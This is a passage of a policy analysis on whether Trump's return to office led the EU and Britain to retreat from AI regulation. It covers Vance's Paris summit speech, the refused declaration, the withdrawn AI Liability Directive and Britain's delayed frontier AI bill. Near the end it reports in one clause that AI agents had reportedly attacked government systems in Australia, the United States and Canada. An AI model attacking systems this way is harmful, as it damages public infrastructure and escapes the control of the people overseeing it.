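However, Macron and the Americans disagreed strongly about China. Macron said he wanted to work with everyone on AI, including the Chinese. Worldcrunch reports that at the official dinner that evening, Vance left the room just before the Chinese vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, began to speak.

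### Vance's speech

Vance spoke for about 15 minutes on Tuesday morning. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he thanked the hosts and then said he would talk about AI's opportunities, not AI safety, which the first summit had been named for. He then made four points: American AI would remain the world's standard and the US would remain other countries' preferred partner; excessive regulation could kill the industry; AI had to stay free of ideological bias; and the administration would pursue AI growth in a way that benefited workers.

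The speech combined arguments, a threat and an offer, which would influence other governments in different ways. Press reports tended to treat it as one long warning.

Vance's speech was mostly argument. He said that the United States led in AI because it had left developers alone, that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety", and that countries also needed power plants and chip factories. He suggested that large companies ask for safety rules because such rules protect them from smaller competitors, so governments should check who benefits. This suspicion is reasonable, and some left-wing critics of frontier regulation share it. But it is hard to square with Vance's complaints about European rules, because the EU's content law places its strictest duties on the largest platforms, several of them American.

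An argument like this can change a government's policy only by persuading that government, and many people in Paris already agreed with it. Vance himself said he liked to see a "deregulatory flavor" in many of the conference's conversations.

Vance made the threat in two sentences. He said the administration was troubled by reports that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws on US tech companies with international footprints", and added, "America cannot and will not accept that". He did not name a government or a penalty. He was objecting to new burdens, but he gave two EU laws as examples of existing ones: the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, and the GDPR. He did not name the AI Act or mention its tier for the most powerful models.

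A listener in Brussels could still have thought the threat covered the AI Act, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models were due to start that August and would fall mainly on American companies. But a European government trying to appease Vance based only on the speech would have started with content moderation and privacy.

Vance said that America wanted to work with "all of you", on condition that international rules encouraged AI instead of strangling it, and he invited other countries to copy the American model "if it makes sense for your nations". He also warned that accepting cheap technology from authoritarian states would mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". The Associated Press, in *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025), interpreted the speech as a message that the United States has room for its allies but is also willing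 to leave them behind. Vance did not say what a partner would get or what a country that declined would lose.

Near the end he added that his message did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to keep adversaries from gaining AI capabilities that threatened everyone. So the administration accepted that powerful AI could be dangerous, at least in the hands of a hostile state.

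Vance's speech is incomplete evidence of coercion by the tests that Simmons and colleagues set. It shows who was applying pressure and, in general terms, what they wanted, but not how the pressure would work. Other events that month partly filled the gap. Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminum, which affected both Britain and the EU, so European leaders in the hall could infer the penalties without Vance naming them. Trump's order on tariffs in response to foreign technology rules followed later in February.

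### How the Europeans answered

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen spoke next, but Vance did not stay to listen. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she said that the AI Act gave 450 million people one set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones, and that "safety is in the interest of business". She then conceded that the EU had to make things easier and cut red tape, and said it would.

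Von der Leyen's speech was mostly about investment. DW, the German broadcaster, counted one use each of "rules" and "regulations". She launched InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI in Europe. Private investors and companies had already pledged €150 billion of this through a separate scheme, the EU AI Champions Initiative, so InvestAI itself added €50 billion. The plan included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", computing centers large enough to train the most complex models, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025).

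Macron closed the summit. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that he too wanted less red tape but defended regulation as a way to keep the public from rejecting AI. "We need a trustworthy AI," he said. Macron and von der Leyen had made both points before, and neither promised to change any particular law.

The two speeches were minutes apart, so the Commission must have prepared its €200 billion program before the first. The idea of gigafactories also seems to predate the new US administration. Agence Europe's *European Commission announces €200 billion AI investment initiative* refers to an item on them 35 issues earlier. Since Agence Europe is a daily bulletin, that item was published in early January at the latest, and more likely in December.

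| Announcement or text | When it became public | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Summit renamed for "action" | By July 2024 | Neither the US vote nor Vance's speech |
| EU gigafactories, in some form | By early January 2025 | The US vote |
| Emirati investment in France | 6 February | The US vote and Trump's inauguration |
| Near-final declaration | 7 February | The same |
| France's €109 billion total | 9 February | The same |
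| Macron's promise to simplify rules | 10 February | The same |
| InvestAI and von der Leyen's promise to cut red tape | 11 February | All of these and Vance's speech |

Only the announcement in the last row came after Vance's speech, and EU leaders had already made that promise three months earlier in the Budapest Declaration. The speech therefore caused very little of what the Europeans announced in Paris. The dates are weaker evidence against the election as a cause, because everyone involved had known since November who would be in the White House and roughly what the new administration thought of European rules.

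### What the declaration said

The declaration's six priorities included wider access to AI, "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, good effects on jobs, and sustainability for people and the planet. Some participants launched a platform and incubator for "public interest AI" to pursue these priorities. The declaration also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and called for a network of observatories to study AI's effect on work.

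The summit's statement dealt with safety in one short paragraph. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. They promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity" (roughly, disinformation). The Bletchley Declaration had warned of catastrophic harm, but the Paris statement did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI, and it contained no new requests for the companies that build the most powerful models.

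This silence came even though a large group of experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had published the first *International AI Safety Report* a week earlier. CSIS adds that many of the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had done so, but none presented its framework in Paris. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign the text because it was so vague. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

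The declaration was not binding and repealed nothing, so it was a change of tone. American influence could explain that change, since the Trump administration was already in office when the drafters finished. But the Americans reportedly objected to the phrases about inclusion, sustainability and international cooperation, and all of those stayed in, two of them in the title. If the French had been willing to rewrite the text to please Washington, they would presumably have started with those phrases. France had also planned since mid-2024 to give safety a smaller place. The safety paragraph was more likely thin because the hosts wanted it that way.

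The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries signed the text on the day. CSIS later counted 61 countries and regional blocs, compared with 29 signatories at Bletchley and 11 at Seoul. The Paris signatories included India, Japan, Canada, Australia, China, the EU and the African Union. China's signature surprised some observers, although it had also signed at Bletchley.

### Why the United States refused

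The American delegation gave no official reason for refusing to sign, so the published explanations are second-hand. An official from a signatory country who was present for the talks said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off, according to a Financial Times report reposted in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. Politico's sources, cited in heise's *AI summit in Paris*, pointed to the calls for sustainable and inclusive AI. The two explanations are compatible, and both fit an administration that had already left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

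None of these sources said that the declaration was too strict about frontier AI, and it contained hardly anything on that subject to object to. The refusal is good evidence that the election ended American support for this kind of international statement, but weaker evidence of what Washington thought about testing powerful models.

### Was Britain following Washington?

Britain's refusal is harder to interpret. It had started the summit series and signed similar declarations at Bletchley and Seoul. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025), published just before 2 pm on Tuesday, mentions reports that Britain would stay out after the Americans had raised concerns about the wording. The prime minister's office would not comment on "live" discussions. Three hours later, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*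 (2025), the office said that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal well enough with "harder questions" about national security, and that the decision had nothing to do with the United States.

Going by their statements, Britain thought the declaration was too weak, while the United States disliked its ambitions. The Law Gazette remarked that the two countries had apparently refused to sign for opposite reasons.

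There are several reasons to doubt the official explanation. A person close to the British government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is nearly the opposite of unclear. The government also said it agreed with much of the declaration. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who found it "difficult to pinpoint" what ministers objected to. The BBC also reported that Britain wanted to stay on good terms with Trump and so did not plan to retaliate immediately against the new steel tariffs. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it left room to work closely with "our US partners".

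However, Britain did sign separate agreements at the summit on cybersecurity and sustainability. A government that simply copied Washington would have avoided the sustainability agreement. A British source quoted by PYMNTS complained of specific language that Britain had been unable to amend, and said the French approach differed from that of the 2023 summit. This suggests that British officials had their own objections during the drafting. The stress on security also fits the government's decision three days later to rename AISI the AI Security Institute. The minister Twycross (2025) gave the same reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, but this is weaker evidence because governments rarely change an official explanation once they have one.

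The philosopher John Tasioulas, in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, attributed Britain's refusal both to alignment with the United States and to an older British preference for lighter rules. That seems about right. If the Americans had signed, Britain would have had to stand alone against some 60 governments over a non-binding text it mostly agreed with. It is hard to believe its complaints about clarity were strong enough for that. The American refusal probably made the British one possible, even if nobody in Washington asked Britain to refuse.

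This makes the British refusal one of the better pieces of evidence for American influence, but it is not evidence of a retreat on frontier AI. By refusing, Britain did not give up any safety measure it had adopted or promised. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the Labour government was still pledging binding rules for the most powerful models, and thought the refusal might be more about signals to markets and trade partners than about policy.

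### DeepSeek and the inauguration

A second event makes all the evidence from early 2025 harder to interpret. On 20 January, the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's AI order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 came close to the best American models of that kind, cost much less to use, and was free for anyone to download. A week later, shares in Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell 17 percent as investors reacted to the news.

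Until DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, Western politicians could assume that China was some way behind in AI. If R1 frightened European governments into putting speed ahead of caution, their speeches could have sounded the same as if they feared Trump. Because both events happened on the same day, we cannot tell from timing alone which of them prompted a later statement. DeepSeek would very likely have released R1 under a President Harris too, so a retreat that R1 caused belongs to the shared-pressure account.

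The content of a government's response is better evidence of its motive than the date. A government worried about China would spend more on computing power and on its own developers, and might relax the rules that bind them. One worried about Washington would ease the rules that American companies dislike, starting with the Digital Services Act and the GDPR, the two that Vance named. In Paris the Europeans announced money and computing centers and made general promises to cut red tape, but offered nothing on either law. That looks more like a response to Chinese competition than to American pressure. But the EU's competitiveness program was heading the same way before R1's release and Trump's election, so most of what happened in Paris can be explained without either.

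There is little direct evidence that DeepSeek changed European leaders' minds. Von der Leyen told the summit that the AI race was only beginning and that leadership was still "up for grabs". R1 had just made that easier to believe, since it suggested that a latecomer could catch up without an American budget. On this reading, DeepSeek encouraged Europeans as well as alarming them. Macron compared the French investments with Stargate, an American project, while the trade publication TechInformed compared them with DeepSeek. If Macron had feared China above all, he would hardly have worked to get its signature on the declaration.

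Vance came closer to using DeepSeek as a warning. He didn't name the company, but Hallam links his remarks about cheap technology from authoritarian states to it. Hallam also wonders whether Britain's "harder questions" about national security were also a veiled reference to China. If so, the race with China may have contributed to the British refusal too.

Only a change to a law or legislative proposal would give a clearer answer, since it would show which rules a government was willing to give up and who had asked it to. The Paris summit produced no such change, but on the night it ended the European Commission dropped its proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI.

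## The withdrawal of the EU's AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier for people to sue over harm from AI systems. On the evening of 11 February 2025, hours after Vance had been in Paris attacking European regulation, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Many observers connected the two events, but the Commission denied any link.

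### What the proposal would have done

A person who sues over harm outside a contract normally has to prove that the defendant was at fault, that the claimant suffered damage, and that the fault caused the damage. This is hard with AI systems, because the company holds the technical evidence and it is often unclear how the system works. The directive would have left national liability rules alone and given claimants two kinds of help with proof.

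If an AI system turned down a woman's loan application because of her ethnicity, she would need its technical documents to sue the developer. If the developer refused to hand them over, the directive would have let a court order it to, provided she had shown that her claim was plausible. She could have asked for this order before suing, as Cristina Frattone explains in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), though the court would have had to protect trade secrets. If the developer defied the order, the court would have presumed that it had broken the relevant duty of care.

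She would still have to prove a fault, such as the developer's use of poor training data in breach of the AI Act. The court would then presume that this fault had caused the system's decision, unless the developer showed otherwise. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) lists five failures by developers of high-risk systems that could trigger the presumption. Four concerned data quality, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and cybersecurity, and the fifth was failure to correct problems.

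The directive offered fairly modest help. Developers would still have been liable only if they were at fault, and the woman might have lost her claim if a bank employee had made the final decision on the system's advice. The EU had also just revised its product liability law, which lets people claim for injury, property damage or data loss caused by defective software without proving fault. The directive mattered most for harms that this law leaves out, such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses.

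Very little of the proposal was specific to frontier AI. Courts could have ordered disclosure only for high-risk systems, a category that depends on how a system is used. According to a Commission staff document reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), the presumption of causation also covered other AI systems, so it might have helped someone harmed by a general-purpose chatbot. But for those systems it applied only if causation was excessively difficult to prove. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that a study for the Parliament in September 2024 proposed extending the directive to general-purpose AI, which suggests that the Commission had not designed it for such models.

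Dropping the directive was a retreat because the Commission had formally proposed it. It was mainly a retreat on AI regulation in general. It was also a slight retreat on frontier AI, since the prospect of being sued gives any developer some reason to be careful.

### The state of the file before the summit

Parliament and the member states set the proposal aside until they had finished the AI Act. The Commission still supported the proposal in July 2024, when it sent them an updated version. Paolo Sasdelli of the law firm Bird & Bird says governments had never shown much interest (*Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*). A summary of an MLex report on Lexis+, written before the September study appeared, describes France and the Netherlands as particularly skeptical.

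The opposition hardened that autumn. Hungary then chaired the Council, where the member states negotiate laws, and asked governments for their views. The Council circulated their replies on 17 October 2024 as *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). According to Nannini, France saw no justification for the proposal and thought it could "do more harm than good". Austria, Belgium and Czechia also had reservations, and Czechia pointed out that nobody had produced court cases showing a need for the law. Croatia, the Netherlands and Sweden were more sympathetic to its aims but found it too complex. The disclosure rule caused the most discussion, partly because Italy, Lithuania and others had no comparable procedure.

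*France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU’s AI Liability Directive* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported on the dispute on 24 October, 12 days before the US vote. MLex's *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* reported that several governments repeated their doubts at a technical meeting on 11 November. By December, some had suggested abandoning the negotiations, according to the law firm Freshfields' tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*.

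The European Parliament was divided over the directive. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on it, wanted to continue, and in January 2025 he published a timetable with votes in early 2026. The same month Kosma Złotowski, who was drafting the opinion of the committee on the internal market, called the directive "premature and unnecessary". At a debate shortly before the summit, a Liberal member said that many of the stakeholders she had met wanted the Commission to withdraw it (Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*). The proposal was in serious trouble but still had a chance, since Social Democrats and the radical left supported it and Poland, which had taken over the Council chair from Hungary, was interested in continuing.

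### How the directive got onto the list

The Commission announces withdrawals in an annex to its annual work programme. It was finishing the 2025 programme before Vance spoke. Agence Europe's *Work programme for 2025 focused on simplifying EU rules*, which probably appeared on 10 February, described a draft with 28 withdrawals. The campaign group The Good Lobby posted a copy of the draft the next day. This version of the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2025* (2025) does not include the AI Liability Directive among the withdrawals and still lists it as number 57 of the pending proposals. A note above the withdrawals reads: "Additional files under consideration will be added".

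The European Commission published the final annex on the evening of 11 February. It lists 37 withdrawals, with the AI Liability Directive at number 32. Compared with the earlier list, it leaves out two proposals and adds 11, including the directive. The other additions include proposals on value-added tax, the return of migrants, sovereign bonds, and patents needed for technical standards, as well as an equal treatment directive that member states had blocked since 2008.

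So the Commission added the liability directive to its list of withdrawals after the leaked draft and before the evening of 11 February. These dates don't establish when it decided to do so. The Good Lobby called its copy an "early draft", so it may have been several days old, and the Commission was already considering further files.

Late on the day of the announcement, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers, users see EU’s AI liability law dropped* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, had "strongly pushed" for the withdrawal, and that Michael McGrath, the justice commissioner responsible for the directive, was "not fully invested in defending the file". Nannini reports that McGrath publicly defended the directive that day. Both accounts can be true, since a commissioner may publicly defend a proposal without fighting for it among colleagues. In March, McGrath said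 he supported the decision to withdraw the directive.

Virkkunen and McGrath both joined the Commission in December 2024, after it had updated the proposal in July and before it dropped the proposal in February. This change of personnel resulted from the European elections, not the American one.

### From announcement to formal withdrawal

Parliament and the Council had about six months to respond to the announcement. In April, Voss and the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei wrote to the Commission that negotiators had left safeguards out of the AI Act because they expected the liability directive to cover them. Two days later, Virkkunen told Parliament's legal affairs committee that the EU should fully implement the AI Act before proposing new rules. She also argued that a directive would not have produced uniform rules, because each member state implements directives in its own way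 (Kroet (2025), in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*). Voss replied that a single digital market needed liability rules anyway. The internal market committee sided with Virkkunen and called for the directive to be rejected.

The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it on 6 October (Council of the European Union, *Withdrawal of Commission proposals*, 2025). It kept another proposal on the February list, the equal treatment directive, after months of campaigning (Agence Europe, *European Commission keeps anti-discrimination directive on agenda*). Consumer groups also campaigned for AI liability rules, but without success.

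### Four explanations

| Who gave it | Explanation |
|---|---|
| The Commission's work programme | "No foreseeable agreement" on the proposal |
| Virkkunen | Cutting red tape to make Europe more competitive, without US influence |
| Voss | Lobbying by industry, above all large technology companies |
| Nannini and some press accounts | Alignment with American priorities around the time of Vance's speech |

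The official reason fits the record of the previous autumn. McGrath said in CSIS's *The Future of Transatlantic Digital Collaboration with EU Commissioner Michael McGrath* (2025) that the opposition was "more on the Council side" and that there was no realistic path to agreement. But a deadlock doesn't force the Commission to act. The equal treatment directive had been stuck for 17 years, while governments had been seriously discussing the liability proposal for well under a year. The deadlock made the proposal easy to drop, but it doesn't explain why the Commission wanted to drop it.

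Virkkunen's appeal to competitiveness points to a motive that predates the US vote. Whether the withdrawal helped European companies is less clear. Nannini argues that it left them facing 27 national systems, which large foreign companies can handle more easily than start-ups. The Draghi report had criticized this kind of fragmentation. Frattone thinks businesses lost less than victims did, because the directive would have harmonized only procedure and companies would have needed national lawyers anyway.

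Voss told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "the Commission has caved" to lobbyists who saw liability rules as a threat to their business. A lobby group representing Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had asked the EU to consider withdrawing the proposal, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages*. Another technology lobby group, CCIA Europe, welcomed the decision. This shows that American companies wanted the withdrawal, but not that they caused it. Voss's party group also supported the withdrawal. He had posted that the Commission was choosing a "Wild West approach" that benefited only Big Tech, but the post disappeared within a day. Nannini assumes this was due to pressure from party leaders.

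The main evidence for American pressure is the timing. Nannini sees the coincidence with the summit as a sign of "deliberate recalibration" toward Washington. Some press reports mentioned Vance's warning alongside the withdrawal, including Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*, which covers Virkkunen's denial in a Financial Times interview. Frattone accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission but says the proposal already had poor prospects. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* mentions pressure after the US election but also calls the directive "always on shaky ground".

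Neither Nannini nor Frattone names an American official who asked for the withdrawal, which is a serious gap under Simmons and colleagues' tests for coercion. The two EU laws that Vance had criticized by name stayed in force.

The denials don't settle the matter either. McGrath said that the withdrawal "wasn't a response to any event or any geopolitical context". Mügge and Saari (2025), in *The EU AI Policy Pivot*, point out that admitting to American pressure would damage the EU's pride and credibility, so officials would deny it whether or not it was true. They think the directive fell because the Commission could not get enough support for it, which they call "a sign of dissensus, not consensus".

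Member-state opposition and the new Commission's wish to simplify digital law are together enough to explain the withdrawal, though American pressure may have made the choice easier. The case is not fully independent evidence for the shared-pressure account, because France led the opposition to the directive and had helped lead opposition to the rules for foundation models a year earlier. The two episodes therefore partly reflect the same government's preferences.

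### Why the timing is weak evidence

A date helps to identify a cause only if the event would probably have happened at another time without that cause. The Commission was going to publish its withdrawals in the work programme whatever its reasons for each one, so the news would have come out on the evening of 11 February whether it dropped the directive because of Washington or because of France. The date is therefore not evidence for one explanation over the other.

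Hours after Vance's speech, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive. The same list of withdrawals included a proposal on fishing in the southern Indian Ocean, which can be explained without Vance, so the timing alone does not show that his speech caused the directive's withdrawal.

The late addition of the directive is slightly better evidence of American influence, because a decision made under sudden pressure would probably appear late in the drafting. But ten other proposals appeared equally late, and most of them had little to do with Vance's complaints. If officials added the directive before Tuesday morning, Vance's speech cannot have prompted them, although Trump's return to office still could have.

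Documents from inside the Commission would be much stronger evidence. A list dated autumn 2024 that marked the directive for withdrawal would nearly rule out the new US administration as the cause. Emails between the staffs of Virkkunen, McGrath and von der Leyen could show who asked for the addition, when and why. The European Commission's *Minutes of the 2514th meeting of the Commission* (2025) cover the Strasbourg meeting of 11 February and are an obvious place to look, though official minutes often leave out the bargaining beforehand.

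The best evidence from the American side would be a written request, dated before 11 February, that named the directive, ideally with a reply. Testimony against the speaker's interest could also be strong evidence. An official who pushed for the withdrawal and later admitted doing so to avoid tariffs would be far more convincing than a commissioner who denied that motive or an opponent who alleged it.

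## Britain's unpublished frontier AI bill

People inside Britain's governing Labour Party told a newspaper that ministers had delayed a bill on frontier AI, and one of them blamed Donald Trump. The bill dealt almost entirely with the most powerful models, so delaying it was a retreat on frontier AI itself. The EU's liability directive had mostly concerned other systems, and European Commission officials denied that Washington had anything to do with ending it.

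Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 general election promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. This went further than the outgoing Conservative government had. Nover notes in *From Sunak to Starmer* that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit, preferred voluntary agreements and did not call for an AI law.

According to The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI* (2025), ministers in the new government planned a short bill to address the fear that AI could become a danger to humanity. It would have required companies to hand over large models for testing by AISI. Jackson's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (2025) explains that the bill would have made an existing promise legally binding. Nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had agreed in November 2023 to let governments test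 their frontier models before release. Neither article mentions a power to block a release.

Before the 2024 election, a Commons committee was already concerned about press reports that AISI could not get some developers' models for the testing they had agreed to at Bletchley, according to Computer Weekly. So Britain's dependence on the goodwill of US companies was an argument for the bill while Joe Biden was still president.

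### The King's Speech of July 2024

At the start of each session of Parliament, the monarch reads a speech, written by ministers, that lists the laws the government plans to pass. Nover reports that the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, planned to include the AI bill in the speech of 17 July 2024, but the government removed it at the last minute without saying why. The speech still included a vaguer promise to seek appropriate legislation for developers of the most powerful models.

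Nover gives two possible reasons, both domestic and both from people who were not speaking for the government. A technology executive told the Financial Times of a "suspicion" that ministers had not wanted to undermine their message about economic growth. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that each department gets a limited number of bills per session, and thought AI had ranked below the two technology bills that did appear, on cybersecurity and digital information.

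In February 2024 a House of Lords committee also concluded that British AI policy focused too narrowly on safety and risked missing the technology's opportunities, according to Research Live's *UK ‘too focused on safety’ in AI and LLM policy, says Lords* (2024).

The shared-pressure account fits this delay best. The delay came in July 2024, almost sixteen weeks before the US vote, while Biden's own order on frontier models was still in force. Starmer's ministers are unlikely to have dropped the bill to avoid offending Trump if he won, because they renewed their promise after his victory. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would bring in the legislation within a year. In December, with Trump already elected, he appeared to tell the Commons science and technology committee that the bill was at an advanced stage.

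### The Guardian's report of a rethink

On 24 February 2025, two weeks after the Paris summit, The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align themselves with the Trump administration. "Trump's election has led to a rethink," the newspaper wrote. Ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas, but three Labour sources who knew the plans now did not expect it to reach Parliament before the summer.

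One of these people, whom the newspaper calls senior, said the bill was "properly in the background" and that the government had "no hard proposals" yet for what the law would contain. Another said that a version had existed for months but was now uncertain because of Trump, and that ministers were reluctant to do anything that might make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

Three people confirmed the delay, but in the remarks the newspaper printed, only one of them gave Trump as the reason. The line about a rethink is the newspaper's own summary, which may also draw on material the newspaper could not publish.

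The sources are anonymous, so we can't tell their motives. A supporter of the bill might have wanted to embarrass ministers into publishing it, and few explanations would embarrass a Labour government more than deference to Trump. A loyalist might have wanted to blame Trump rather than admit that the bill wasn't ready. The remark about "no hard proposals" suggests that it wasn't ready. If so, publication before Christmas was never realistic, and part of the delay was ordinary slippage.

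But these people knew the plans and spoke directly about motive, and there is little such evidence on the liability directive. The public record also supports them on the timing. Kyle had sounded confident in December, but in February the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told MPs that "there is no bill at the moment". In the roughly two months between, Trump had taken office and revoked Biden's order, and Vance had attacked European regulation in Paris. DeepSeek had also released R1, but neither source mentioned it.

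"Because of Trump" could mean that ministers feared the administration would punish Britain for imposing a new duty on American companies. A law making US firms hand their unreleased models to a British laboratory closely fits Vance's complaint in Paris about "tightening the screws". It could also mean that ministers worried about investment, since a British testing duty looked more burdensome once Washington had dropped its own requirements. The source's remark about attractiveness suggests investment was the concern, as does a plan, mentioned by the Guardian, from Peter Mandelson, then ambassador to Washington, to make Britain the main hub for US AI investment.

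Simmons and colleagues would class the fear of punishment as coercion and the worry about investment as competition. The US election is a cause of the delay under either explanation. Competition would also fit Swank's finding that the countries most like the United States were the quickest to follow its tax reform. As with the liability directive, no American official is known to have asked for the delay, though ministers may have acted on pressure they only expected.

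Jackson quotes Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science and technology committee, as saying that the committee had asked Vallance whether the lack of a bill was a response to Vance and Elon Musk's criticism of Europe's approach. Kyle's department said publicly that it still intended to legislate and was refining proposals that would "incentivise innovation and investment", and it promised a consultation "in due course". The government had given the Guardian much the same answer in February. Neither statement mentioned the United States, though two weeks before the Guardian's story the prime minister's office had denied any American influence on Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration.

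That omission proves little, because press officers avoid the subject of Trump for many reasons. Still, the bill's delay in early 2025 is better evidence for the US election explanation than anything that happened in Paris or to the liability directive. The bill concerned frontier AI, the delay followed the election, and at least one person who knew the plans said the election caused it.

### Copyright and a larger bill

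Ministers were also losing an argument about copyright. They had proposed letting AI companies train models on online material, including creative work, without first getting permission. Artists including Paul McCartney and Elton John campaigned against the idea. The dispute came to a head over the data bill, one of the two technology bills in the 2024 King's Speech. In spring 2025 the House of Lords voted several times to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used.

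The Guardian had stressed in February that the frontier bill was separate from the copyright proposals, but in June 2025 Kyle planned a wider AI bill covering both safety and copyright for the next session of Parliament. This delayed the testing duty by about a year and tied it to copyright, a bitterly contested issue in British technology policy. The copyright question was still unresolved a year later. In a Lords debate of 4 June 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker complained that the government kept kicking it "down the road" while companies took creative work without consent or payment.

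Copyright convincingly explains the slow progress of the wider bill, but it explains the fate of the short bill less convincingly. If ministers had still been in a hurry to put AISI's testing on a legal footing, they could have introduced the short bill by itself, as they had planned to do before Christmas. By June 2025 they were apparently willing to wait. Kyle may have combined the two subjects because peers and artists were demanding copyright legislation, or because including the short bill, which had become awkward, in a large future bill was an easy way to postpone it. Either motive would have produced the same announcement, so the delay adds support for the shared-pressure account but doesn't rule out the influence that the Guardian's source had described four months earlier.

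### From binding rules to filling gaps

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in September 2025 and appeared before Onwurah's committee that December. Onwurah later recalled that Kendall had promised to bring in "appropriate legislation to address any gaps" in the regulation of AI. This was much weaker than the Labour manifesto's promise of rules for the companies building the most powerful models, because it applied only where somebody could show that existing law fell short.

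In February 2026 Onwurah joined a hearing of another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, and asked Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, whether the government had finished its analysis of the gaps (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Narayan said he had "not seen a single look" at the gaps for AI as a whole. He said the government considered one kind of harm at a time, and gave the example of online safety law, which did not cover some chatbots. When Onwurah asked whether AISI would get a statutory footing, Narayan replied that it had better access to unreleased models than any comparable body in the world and that he saw no reason to change how it worked. He promised to keep the question under review.

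The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. A week later, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told MPs that AISI was one of the few laboratories in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies on their models before release, including Anthropic's Mythos. Labour had wanted a law in 2024 because voluntary access seemed unreliable, but ministers were now citing the success of that access when MPs asked about legislation.

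Narayan gave the fullest version of this argument on 8 July 2026, in evidence published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether it was satisfactory that AISI had no legal power to make companies hand over their models before release. Narayan answered with two facts:

- To his knowledge, no country outside the United States got access to unreleased models through a legal requirement.
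- Britain was the only country outside the United States that could test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

Narayan said that none of these companies was incorporated in Britain or trained its models there, and that they cooperated because AISI's staff were good enough to be useful to them. He said Britain had a "very tenuous ability" to get access "as a result of capability, not statute", and asked why anyone would replace a method that was working. He did not rule out a law later.

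A minister told Parliament that Britain's access to the models was fragile and that this was a reason to be careful about legislating. This statement is the best direct evidence of supplier dependence in the British case. It also went somewhat against the minister's own interest, since ministers do not usually like to call their own arrangements tenuous.

Maynard drew the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. AISI could produce only interim results for two of Anthropic's newest models because the company allowed so little time for testing, and Maynard said Britain was "completely reliant on the Americans to get it right". Narayan disputed the claim about AISI's testing but conceded that Britain could not stop a release. Earlier in the hearing, the committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, had said that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in recent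 weeks, and Narayan had not contested this. If Byrne was right, holding back from regulating the companies had not secured Britain's access to their models.

### Andy Burnham's government

Less than three weeks after that hearing, Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister. Starmer had put economic growth first and expected AI to supply part of it. Burnham cared more about the cost of living, regional power and social care, and he spread responsibility for technology policy across several departments (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). Byrne had told the July hearing about press reports that Burnham's team worried about an AI policy built around the United States and uncritical enthusiasm for technology. Burnham also gave Narayan a seat in the cabinet.

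If Starmer's growth agenda had been the main obstacle to the bill, the bill should now have had a better chance. Public pressure was also rising. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned with a warning about human extinction, and AI agents had reportedly attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI law and a new oversight body with real powers (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

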